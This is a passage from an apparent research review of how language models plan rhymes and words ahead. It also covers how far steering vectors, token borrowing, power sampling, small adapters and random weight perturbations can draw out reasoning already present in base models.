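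Qwen-3 seems to work differently. Hanna and Ameisen found that its larger versions begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that signal the line is about to end direct attention back to the first line's last word, and the model retrieves the sound it has to match. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another couplet, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words in between changed too, but a steered model was as likely to complete the rhyme after the original words as after the altered ones. So the models showed forward planning but no strong backward planning.

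Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They wrote a steering vector for each pair of rhyme sounds:

$$v = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_{\text{target}} - \bar{h}_{\text{source}}).$$

Each *h̄* is the model's average activation over 85 first lines with the same rhyme sound. Adding *v* at a single token of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models. In Gemma2 9B, for example, a line that had ended "where true joy will sing" instead ended "bathed in a golden light".

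To check for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the models to supply a new final word. The models could infer the rhyme only from the rest of the second line. They produced the right sound more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, starting at 1 billion parameters.

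Ma and Rui asked where models keep the rhyme. They used activation patching, which replaces a model's activations at one token with those from another prompt, here one with a different rhyme. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations at every layer:

| Model | Patch at the first line's last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
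| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could detect the rhyme at the line break in all three of the largest models, but only Gemma-3-27B used it there. In that model, five attention heads (the units that copy information between tokens) accounted for about 90% of the effect. Each figure comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, but such a small sample can't explain so large a difference between the models.

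### Why the studies disagree

The two 2026 studies that compare model families agree on most of the facts. Like Ma and Rui, Maar and colleagues could steer a rhyme from the line break in Gemma3 27B. The only other model that responded strongly there was Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In the remaining models, interventions worked at the last word of the first line.

Whether that counts as planning depends on the definition. Interventions at the last word usually work in the lower layers, where the activations still largely represent the word itself. In one of Ma and Rui's examples, replacing the activations for "dark" with those for "night" at the start of the network led the model to end its line with "light". This is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, so a model that refers back to that word only when choosing a rhyme would respond in the same way. Maar and colleagues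 count this as forward planning, while Ma and Rui describe it as the model conditioning on the rhyme word. Ma and Rui's description seems better, because a model can refer back to the previous line without having planned the next one.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3, as did Maar and colleagues, so their dispute over backward planning needs an explanation other than the choice of model. Their methods differed in two ways. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number, so their steering was probably weaker. They also kept steering the model while it chose the final word, which could have hidden any help the preceding words gave in choosing it. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering when the model chose that word, so their test is more sensitive.

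This test does not show how early the preparation starts, because a model could pass by adapting only the last two or three words of a line. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme mostly affect the output towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in a minority of Qwen-3's couplets, where features for a word such as "night" produced the whole phrase "in the night". Most open models therefore probably prepare a rhyme over a few words rather than a whole line.

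Haiku seems to differ from the open models by planning a particular word as well as a sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "light" and "night", the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suspect that planning for specific words emerges as models get larger. Only Anthropic can repeat the Haiku experiments, and nobody has tested Haiku and the open models with the same method. Today's strongest models are far more capable than any of these and may plan much further ahead.

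*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition and reaches a different verdict again. It counts a model as planning only if the model has a feature that promotes a specific later word, and if suppressing that feature removes the word and also changes the next token and at least one token in between. Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "a crunchy habit" and had no such feature, so by this standard it improvised. However, the test would not detect a plan for a sound rather than a specific word.

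### Checks on base models

Haiku and the Qwen-3 models in the main experiments had been through post-training. Ma and Rui do not state which versions they used. These results could therefore reflect planning that models learned after pretraining. Three studies tested base models.

Hanna and Ameisen ran the article and verb tasks on Qwen-3 base models in an appendix. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, the base models wrote "an" when needed more often than the post-trained ones, so post-training did not create this ability. On the verb task, only the post-trained models learned to write "is" reliably, although the base models could work out the number. The researchers suggest the results differ because article choice resembles pretraining text, while counting problems are a focus of post-training. These tests measured only output, so they do not show that the base models choose "an" using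 a feature for the planned noun.

The interventions by Maar and colleagues partly fill that gap, because 11 of their 23 models were base models. Steering shifted both rhymes and articles in all 11, though it was much less effective on rhymes in the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. The base versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B also responded to steering at the line break, so pretraining had already built the less common mechanism, in which the model stores a rhyme at the line break and uses it later. Post-trained models rhymed better and mostly scored higher on the planning measures.

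Nainani and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma-2-2B on short programming problems. Of the 60 that the post-trained model could solve, they found 13 where it planned and 11 where it improvised. The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If its six failures had been spread at random among the 24 problems, all six would have been planning problems only about 1.3% of the time. However, problems that call for planning may be harder.

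In one failure, the base model had to compute a tetrahedral number (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid). The correct formula contains the factor *n* + 2. The model had features for the "2" but also for a minus sign from a wrong formula, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, it wrote the correct one. The base model already had the better plan, and post-training seems to have helped it select that plan over the wrong one.

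Researchers partly understand how next-token training could produce such plans. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) points out that a prediction error at a later token can also adjust the computation at an earlier one, because attention connects them. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences that began with random tokens and ended with whichever tokens had most often followed "A". To predict the ending, a model has to record at each random token whether "A" came just before it, which doesn't help it predict the next token. When the researchers blocked the training signal from later tokens, two-layer models could not learn the task.

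How much a model plans also depends on what it has to predict. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that small models' activations mostly carried information about the next few tokens when the models generated strings from an artificial grammar, but about much later tokens when they had to find a path. These results are based on measuring information, so they share the weakness of probes.

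Pretraining may still do little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still continues from the correct "an" in the training text. In RL, it has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that RL may therefore encourage planning more strongly, but they did not test this.

### How close a planned word is to a reusable subtask

A feature for "accountant" selects one word and affects the article before it. Each grid-world controller did much more, producing many moves towards a subgoal and working in new sequences. The features for planned words are reusable in that they respond to the word in general, not only when the model is about to write it. The mechanisms that prepare for the word are more specialised. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little to answering questions, and Hanna and Ameisen describe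 Qwen-3's planning abilities as piecemeal.

A planned word in a program can be closer to a subtask. On a problem that asks for the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, the post-trained Gemma-2-2B had an active feature for "sort" before it began writing the code. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model left out the sorting step and the program failed. The base model never planned to sort and made the same mistake. The base model may well be able to sort a list when asked, which would mean that post-training only taught it when to sort, but the researchers did not test this.

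Arithmetic is the clearest example of a reusable step in these studies. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Haiku that responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It was active in plain sums, a table of astronomical measurements and academic citations. In the citations, Haiku predicts the year of publication by adding the journal's volume number to the year before its first issue. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Similar features for 4 plus 5 supply an intermediate result when Haiku works out (4 + 5) × 3. Addition is therefore a primitive skill that serves several tasks, and the replacement result is evidence that the model uses it. But Haiku is a post-trained model, so we can't tell from this experiment whether pretraining built the skill.

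## Draw out reasoning behaviours without retraining

The interventions so far changed a rhyme, an article or a sum. Hard problems also require broader behaviours, such as checking a result or giving up on an approach that isn't working. If a base model already has these behaviours, researchers should be able to bring them out without changing its weights, for example by adding vectors to its activations or supplying some of the tokens in its answer.

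### Checking and backtracking before RL

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for four behaviours in base models:

- *Verification*: checking an intermediate result.
- *Backtracking*: dropping an approach after finding a fault in it.
- *Subgoal setting*: splitting the problem into smaller steps.
- *Backward chaining*: working from the desired result towards the starting point.

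"Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners" compared Qwen-2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A player using backward chaining would start from 32, notice that it equals 8 × 4, and look for a way to make 8 from the other three numbers.

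Both models began with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of the same RL training, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate as it verified and backtracked more. Llama did little of either throughout training. Before RL, Qwen already showed all four behaviours more often than Llama, and more often even than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which rarely backtracked.

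To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, the researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama before RL on example solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the examples included backtracking, Llama then improved about as much as Qwen during RL. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked just as well, provided they contained the behaviours. Examples with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length, left Llama at 30–35%. When the examples contained all four behaviours, RL strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two.

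This is good evidence that RL needs some instances of a behaviour to reinforce. It does not show that Llama had the behaviours before priming, because priming changes the weights and could have taught them. Further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the behaviours had a similar effect, so Qwen's initial advantage may come from its training data.

Counting behaviours in a model's text can also mislead. Late in RL, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer, though it was probably still checking each one. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that the behaviours reasoning models show more often than ordinary instruction-following models do are not the best predictors of success. A better test is to trigger a behaviour and see whether accuracy improves.

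### One vector for each kind of step

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, ran a test of this kind. They built a hybrid in which a base model writes the answer while a trained model determines which behaviour to trigger. In the version revised for the 2026 ICML conference, the method has four stages:

1. *Discover the categories.* The trained model answers 12,102 exam questions, and the researchers average its activations over each of the 430,122 sentences it writes. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to reconstruct each average from at most three active features. It has between 5 and 50 features in total, so each one has to stand for a broad type of sentence.
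2. *Name them.* A language model reads example sentences for each feature and writes a label, such as "Arithmetic Computation" or "Problem Decomposition".
3. *Fit a vector for each category.* The base model reads solutions by the trained model. Wherever its most likely next token differs from the one in the solution, training adjusts the vector for the current category to make the solution's token more probable.
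4. *Steer the base model.* As the base model writes a new answer, the trained model reads along. The autoencoder turns the trained model's activations into a category, and the researchers add the matching vector to the base model's activations.

If *h* is the base model's activation vector and *c* the category, the change is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha(h,c)\,v_c,$$

where *v<sub>c</sub>* is the vector for the category and a second small network sets its strength, *α*. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers steered about 12% of tokens.

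They measure success by recovery, the share of the accuracy gap between the base model and the trained model that the intervention closes:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

If the base model scores 60%, the trained model 80% and the hybrid 75%, recovery is 75%.

Average recovery was about 76% for the Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which were trained from Qwen2.5 base models with RL. It was about 11% for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which were trained with SFT on its answers. The 11% appears to include QwQ-32B, whose developers used both SFT and RL, since the four purely distilled models average about 8.5%.

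The first version of the paper reported a headline recovery of up to 91%, from QwQ-32B on MATH-500, and had no results for Open-Reasoner-Zero. The four distilled models averaged 34% on the same test, and the two largest reached 57% and 58%. The revision therefore strengthens the case that RL draws on existing behaviours but greatly weakens the same case for distillation.

Changes to the method may explain part of the fall. In the first version, the researchers tried several steering strengths at each position and kept the resulting token that had the highest probability under the trained model. The trained model therefore influenced the wording as well as the behaviour.

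The contrast between RL and distillation fits Kou and colleagues' finding that models picked up the word "wait" from written-out reasoning but seldom from RL. Distillation can add habits that the base model lacks, and a vector cannot trigger a habit the model doesn't have. The 2,048-token limit on the solutions used to fit the vectors may also have contributed to the contrast, since it would cut off much of a distilled model's longer reasoning.

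The title's claim that trained models learn *when* to reason has weaker support than the overall recovery. The first version tested it on QwQ-32B and MATH-500, where the base model scored 63.4% and the full hybrid 84.4%. Adding only a single general vector, fitted to samples of the trained model's writing, raised the base model's score to 76.8%. Adding the category vectors but choosing among them at random gave 77.8%. The general vector alone therefore produced nearly two-thirds of the hybrid's gain, without any information about which behaviour was needed when. Choosing the category vectors to fit each point in the reasoning, rather than at random, added about seven points.

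One solution in the revised paper shows how much steering can change an answer. The problem is to find the largest possible value of |*a*| + |*b*| + |*c*| if *ax*² + *bx* + *c* stays between −1 and 1 for every *x* from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-32B gets it wrong without steering. When steered, it first arrives at 1, writes that this seems too low, and tries *a* = 8, *b* = −8 and *c* = 1. It checks the resulting quadratic at three points and gives the correct answer, 17.

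The output does not show where 8, −8 and 1 came from, although it looks like real checking. The problem is also from MATH-500, much of which smaller Qwen2.5 models can complete from memory, so steering could have helped the model either recall the solution or work it out.

### A direction that only the trained model uses for backtracking

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The distilled model wrote solutions to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the places where it backtracked. The researchers then ran both models on these solutions and calculated a steering vector from each:

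$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{before backtracking}} - \bar{h}_{\text{overall}}.$$

The first average covers tokens about 8 to 13 positions before the model backtracks, usually near the start of the previous sentence. A vector from this point is more likely to capture what leads to backtracking than to capture the word "wait".

Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it backtrack much more. The vector worked about as well as the distilled model's own, and the two pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means identical directions). Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Pretraining had apparently built a relevant representation, which fine-tuning then connected to a new behaviour.

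This result lies between elicitation and acquisition. In terms of the four links, the base model has the representation but does not use it to backtrack, so the skill was only partly in place. The result also agrees with the first version of the hybrid experiment, which used the same pair of models and recovered only 1.8 points of a 52-point gap on MATH-500.

However, Ward and colleagues measured backtracking in the steered text by counting "wait" and "hmm". Many base models almost never write "wait", so this one could have changed its approach in other words and still scored zero. The vector has no strong tendency to raise the probabilities of the counted words directly, so it does not simply promote them. But it is also active in many places where the distilled model does not backtrack, and they think it is one of several signals behind backtracking. They tested only one pair of models.

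### Power sampling

Power sampling needs no trained model at all. It tests whether the base model's most probable answers are also its best ones. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing whole answers *x* from the distribution

$$\pi_\alpha(x) \propto p(x)^\alpha, \qquad \alpha > 1,$$

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the base model gives to the complete answer. Raising it to a power makes probable answers more frequent and improbable ones rarer.

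Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which has a 40% probability and one possible continuation, or with B, which has a 60% probability and two equally likely continuations. The one answer that begins with A then has a probability of 40%, and the two that begin with B have 30% each. With *α* = 4, power sampling chooses A about 61% of the time because A leads to the most probable complete answer. Sampling at the equivalent low temperature chooses A only about 16% of the time because it uses the probabilities of A and B without accounting for their continuations.

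Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their algorithm extends the answer by a block of tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It accepts the new version *x′* in place of *x* with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x'\mid x)}\right),$$

where *q* is the probability of producing one version by rewriting the other. After several rounds, it adds the next block. Karan and Du report that this nearly matches RL on MATH-500 and sometimes beats it on other tasks.

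*What RL Brings to Reasoning* found much smaller gains with the same power sampling algorithm. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the RL gain in three pairs of models. On AIME problems, it gave no consistent improvement. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0% on the 2022–2024 contests with either ordinary or power sampling. On AIME 2025, power sampling raised its score from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always taking the most likely token gave 13.3% with far less compute. Qwen3-8B-Base did worse with power sampling than with ordinary sampling on both contests tested.

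Part of the problem was unfinished answers. All methods had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and power sampling raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. The share that ended in repetition nearly doubled, to 13.1%. Repetitive text can be very probable, so power sampling can favour it.

The algorithm may also approximate its target distribution poorly. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that it wastes computation where the base model has only one plausible continuation, and propose rewriting mainly where the model is uncertain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tried a related approach on AIME, restricting the algorithm to places where the base and RL models were likely to differ. This approach scored 9.8%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling.

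*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) studies the power distribution separately from the algorithms that sample from it. It finds that existing samplers do not reach the distribution with realistic amounts of computing. Most of the samplers' gains came from keeping high-probability text, and a simpler search did this nearly as well. Models were then fine-tuned to match the distribution much more closely, but the gains were noisy and depended on the model and task. A better sampler alone is therefore unlikely to close the gap on AIME.

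The failure shows only that the solutions are not reliably among the base model's most probable answers; the model may still be able to produce them. Success on MATH-500 should also be interpreted cautiously, because memorised solutions are highly probable too, and two of Karan and Du's three models are from the Qwen2.5 family.

### One opening word and a few borrowed tokens

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* also compared several other interventions on Qwen3-4B-Base, using 120 problems from AIME 2022–2025. The RL version came directly from this base model, without SFT. The researchers had removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 problems from its RL training set. Each method had 16 attempts per problem:

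| Intervention on the base model | Accuracy per attempt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% | Below zero |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Begin with "Alright", then use the base model's top token where the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Use the RL model's top token where the models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Use the RL model for the whole answer | 19.3% | 100% |

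The method borrows tokens by having both models read the same unfinished answer at every step. If their top choices for the next token differ, it uses the RL model's choice. Otherwise it samples from the base model. It borrowed about 4% of tokens and, on MATH-500, recovered at least 86% of the RL gain in all three pairs of models.

Every answer with borrowed tokens began with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening. Forcing that word alone recovered 35% of the gain, so one word can noticeably improve how the base model works through problems. Wang and colleagues had similar success on MATH-500 with openings they chose without using an RL model. On the harder AIME problems, though, most of the gain came from later tokens.

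Few of those later tokens look like reasoning strategies. Across 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 ordinary attempts, 9,099 replacements changed the text, or about 240 per answer. Three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were opening or pause words. Each replacement can still redirect everything that follows. Answers with borrowed tokens averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's usual length and close to the RL model's 6,504.

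Adding more pause words did not help. One rule inserted "Wait" whenever the base model started a new heading straight after a formula, and accuracy fell by more than half. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens, and all 282 answers with six or more of these insertions were wrong. Yet the RL model writes "Wait" nearly six times per answer, so its gain cannot come from the word's frequency alone.

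These results also complicate the idea that RL mainly teaches a model when to act. The base model's uncertainty was a good guide to where the two models' predictions differed most, but choosing the right token there was harder. Using the base model's top token at the disagreements recovered 51% of the gain, compared with 90.5% for the RL model's token. But the choice of token can itself be a choice of behaviour, as when the RL model writes "Wait" where the base model would have written "So". Both studies could therefore describe the same change at different scales.

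### Whose solution is it?

Recovery measures how well the base model does with help, not how much of the solution came from the base model. Suppose the trained model had memorised the answer to every test problem, while the base model could not do mathematics and could only continue text. Borrowing tokens would insert the correct number whenever the base model was about to write a wrong one. Recovery would be close to 100%, although the base model had contributed only filler.

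The real base models are far more capable than that, but about 240 borrowed tokens could still help them a lot. About 2% of the replacements were numbers, and some of these corrected a value that violated a condition stated earlier in the problem. Even a borrowed word with no mathematical content can steer the answer away from a mistake that the base model would not have avoided on its own.

Steering vectors are a narrower channel for information from the trained model. Fifteen vectors cannot contain the answers to hundreds of problems, as Venhoff and colleagues argue in the first version of their paper, but the trained model also chooses which vector to apply at each point. Steering 12% of a 1,000-token answer involves 120 choices among 15 categories, which could in principle carry up to about 470 bits of information. An AIME answer requires only 10 bits. Nobody trained the system to encode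 answers in these choices, so it probably does not. It does pass on guidance about the next step, and knowing the next step is a large part of solving a problem.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by using no text from a trained model. They froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used RL to train only a steering vector, which is a constant shift at one layer. The only training signal was a reward for correct final answers, with no example answers to fit. A vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the base model and full RL training. It mainly made answers begin with "To", and simply adding "To" to the prompt gave about three-quarters of that vector's gain.

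Vectors at many earlier layers also recovered much of the gain, though not all in the same way. One at the second-to-last layer promoted words such as "calculations" and the symbols that begin comments in Python, which fits the code-writing habit Shao and colleagues found in the same model. A single vector can store little new mathematics, so most of the ability must have come from the frozen model. This is better evidence of elicitation than either hybrid provides. It still does not show whether the model used general methods or recalled stored answers, because the main results are averages over six tests, including the contaminated MATH-500.

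Several controls would help to separate the base model's own skill from the trained model's help:

- *Equal prompts.* In the revised hybrid experiment, the trained models had an instruction to reason step by step and the base models did not. A vector that merely made up for the missing instruction would count as recovery. The base model should get the same instruction.
- *A weaker recipient.* Researchers could give the same kind of help to an early pretraining checkpoint that fails the separate steps of the task. If its accuracy rose by as much, the trained model would be supplying most of the solution. If it hardly improved, the later base model must have contributed something that the checkpoint lacked.
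- *Vectors from the base model's own successes.* Researchers could sample the base model many times, keep its correct answers and fit the vectors to those. High recovery would then need no examples from a trained model.
- *No trained model during the test.* A small controller could learn from one set of problems when to apply each vector, using only the base model's activations. Researchers would then freeze it and test it on new problems. Kobayashi and colleagues' internal RL worked in much this way in their small worlds.
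- *Restricted borrowing.* Researchers could exclude numbers and formulas from the borrowed tokens, or allow only pause words at positions that the RL model selects. A rule that inserts the same words equally often would show whether the positions matter.

There is already some evidence that the base model contributes more than filler. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of base and RL tokens solved 67.5% of the AIME problems. By then, the base and RL models on their own had converged, at 61.6% and 61.4%. Chance does not easily explain the mixture's lead over the RL model, so the base model's tokens must have added something useful, most likely a wider variety of approaches. The mixture's lead over the base model is less certain. The comparison also cannot show that the base model would have found the solutions alone, because the RL model's tokens may supply a crucial step even on problems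 that the RL model never solves.

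## Measure how little training is needed

The steering vector that Sinii and colleagues trained on rewards alone was good evidence of elicitation because a single vector can hold little new mathematics. The same reasoning applies to any kind of training. Researchers limit how many parameters can change, how many examples the model sees or how long its instructions can be, then measure how much of the ability still appears. If a tiny change is enough, the model probably had most of the ability already.

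Counting bits makes this more exact. A change that takes *b* bits to write down has at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> possible versions, so ten bits can select one of 1,024 behaviours. Ten bits cannot contain a method for solving algebra problems, so if a 10-bit change makes a model good at algebra, the frozen model must have supplied the method. A larger change could contain some of the method itself. One ten-thousandth of a 7-billion-parameter model is 700,000 numbers, or 1.4 megabytes at 16 bits each, which is enough to store the text of a long novel. The change therefore has to be small compared with the information the task requires, and its share of the model's weights is a poor measure of that.

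### A hundred numbers or one vector per layer

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) describes one of the tightest restrictions on training, in which researchers trained a few randomly chosen parameters and froze the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The relationship between the number of trained parameters and performance fit a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The pattern held across model families, model sizes and types of task.

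At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as one long sentence. The trainable parameters were chosen at random, so their positions carried no information about the task. The result is therefore strong evidence of elicitation for the part of the gap that closed, which was 50% at best.

However, a given number of parameters does not mean the same thing for every task. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) tested networks in which a few adjustable numbers each changed many weights. Image classifiers of almost the same size needed more of these numbers to learn CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of image, than CIFAR-10, which has 10. A figure such as 100 parameters is easier to interpret when compared with, for example, the number the same model needs for a task it cannot already know.

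Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, restricted the form of the change as well as its size. They started from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used, efficient fine-tuning method. Each layer of a transformer multiplies its activations by weight matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds to *W*. The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

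When the input to the matrix is *z*, LoRA adds *BAz* to the output. If *μ* is the average input, this splits into two parts:

$$BAz = BA\mu + BA(z-\mu).$$

The first part is constant across inputs and the second varies. Gröger and colleagues trained LoRAs on 17 classification and question-answering tasks in 18 models, then ran the models with only one part at a time. The constant part alone kept 85% of the gain. The varying part alone kept 61%, and two other ways of removing the constant part kept 75% and 84%. The constant part is therefore enough for most of the gain, but much of the gain remains without it.

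They then trained the constant directly. Their shift adapter has one vector *b* per layer and adds it to the residual stream at every token of every input:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + b_\ell.$$

This vector is the same whether a question is about law or chemistry, so any difference between the answers has to come from the frozen layers. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the shift adapter has 43,008 parameters and the LoRA has 9.2 million.

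Across the 17 tasks and 18 models, average accuracy was 62.0% without adaptation, 74.5% with LoRA and 74.6% with the shift adapter. The three models without post-training showed the same pattern, with accuracy rising from 59.2% to 74.3% with LoRA and 74.8% with the shift adapter. The two methods also fixed mostly the same questions. Of the questions that one method newly solved, the other also solved 82%, compared with the 51% expected if each method's successes were a random sample of the model's failures.

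All of these training runs were short, though. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, reached only 71.8% in its 500 steps. The experiment shows that a constant vector can match a short run of LoRA, but it doesn't show how well longer training would do.

Much of the gain may also come from learning how to answer. Average accuracy rose from 51.1% to 98.5% on DBpedia, which sorts articles by topic, and from 63.8% to 90.0% on AG News, which sorts news stories. These two tasks account for about a third of the total gain across the 17 tasks. Accuracy rose by only about two points on the school science questions in ARC-Easy and SciQ. A model may identify an article's topic but not give the label the test uses, or it may favour one answer letter, and a constant vector could correct either fault.

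Learning a general way to answer multiple-choice questions can't be the whole explanation, because an adapter trained on one task did not, on average, help with the other 16. Most of these tasks ask for one short answer, so they are good tests of whether a model has knowledge that it fails to use, but much weaker tests of whether it has strategies for long problems.

### The same adapter at successive checkpoints

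Gröger and colleagues trained adapters on 15 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B to find out when the model acquired the skills that the adapters use. The table shows average accuracy on the 17 tasks at seven of those checkpoints. Always giving the most common answer would score 30%. The last column counts the training runs, out of 51, in which neither method beat that score by more than two points.

| Checkpoint | No adaptation | Shift adapter | LoRA | Runs with no clear gain |
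|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 28% | 30% | 32% | 44 |
| 9 billion | 34% | 39% | 40% | 42 |
| 105 billion | 33% | 45% | 45% | 28 |
| 449 billion | 47% | 65% | 65% | 3 |
| 3,896 billion | 56% | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Released base model | 62% | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Released instruct model | 63% | 73% | 73% | 0 |

After 105 billion tokens of training, the model on its own was barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer, but adding a constant vector raised its accuracy by 12 points. By the end of the main pretraining stage, the adapted model scored 72%, and neither mid-training nor post-training raised that by more than about two points. The ability to classify topics and sentiment appeared first. At 9 billion tokens, the shift adapter already raised accuracy on those tasks from 57% to 86%. The ability to answer questions about science, law and medicine appeared much later.

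Comparing checkpoints gives better evidence about pretraining than comparing adapters. The training examples and the form of the adapter stayed the same, so the adapter's failure at early checkpoints shows that it could not supply the ability by itself. Later checkpoints may also learn faster from the same examples, but an adapter that is only a constant vector gives them little capacity to learn a new method.

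A second set of tests shows that LoRA is less restrictive than it appears. The researchers trained adapters to make OLMo-2-7B answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai and Bengali. At the 9-billion-token checkpoint, LoRA succeeded with 40 to 42 of them and the shift adapter with 7 or 8. At the 105-billion-token checkpoint, LoRA succeeded with all 42 and the shift adapter with 38 to 41. The constant part of the LoRA, used alone, produced none of the writing systems at the earlier checkpoint and 37 to 40 at the later one.

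Gröger and colleagues conclude that the early LoRA added something the model lacked. If so, success with LoRA does not show that an ability was latent, even when the LoRA has less than 1% as many parameters as the model. Alternatively, the early checkpoint may already have been able to write some of these scripts but needed more than a constant push. Two examples in the prompt were enough for 16 of them, although the model could have partly copied the script from the examples. The scoring program only checked the script and rejected short or repetitive answers, so these counts may include text that made no sense.

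### Experts among random changes

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, replaced training with guessing. They added random noise to all the weights of a pretrained model, tested the result on a task and repeated this thousands of times. To measure how often a guess helps, they define the solution density

$$\delta(m) = P\big[s(\theta+\varepsilon) \ge s(\theta)+m\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

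where *θ* stands for the model's weights, *s* is its score, *ε* is the noise and *m* is the smallest improvement that counts. In Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, the density rose with size. The guesses that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, so Gan and Isola call them task experts. They describe a large pretrained model as surrounded by a thicket of such experts.

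The computer draws the noise before seeing any results, so only the choice among guesses contains information about the task. Recording which of 5,000 guesses was best takes about 12 bits, and recording the best 50 takes about 400. By this measure, random guessing is far more restricted than a shift adapter, whose 43,008 numbers could hold 86 kilobytes, or about 688,000 bits.

Gan and Isola choose each answer by a vote among the 50 best guesses, a method they call RandOpt. On models with up to 8 billion parameters, it mostly matched or beat standard RL methods that used the same training compute. However, the RL models in the main comparison gave only one answer per question. Voting also helps RL models, and it raised their accuracy on the Countdown number game to about 79%. The single best guess did much worse than the vote of 50.

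They also examined where RandOpt's improvement on GSM8K came from, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. RandOpt scored 86.7%. Its gain included 19.0 percentage points from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 from problems it had got wrong. Less than half of the improvement therefore involved better answers, and some of that may come from voting. A random change that makes a model put its answer after the right marker is an expert by this definition, but it is not evidence about how well the model reasons.

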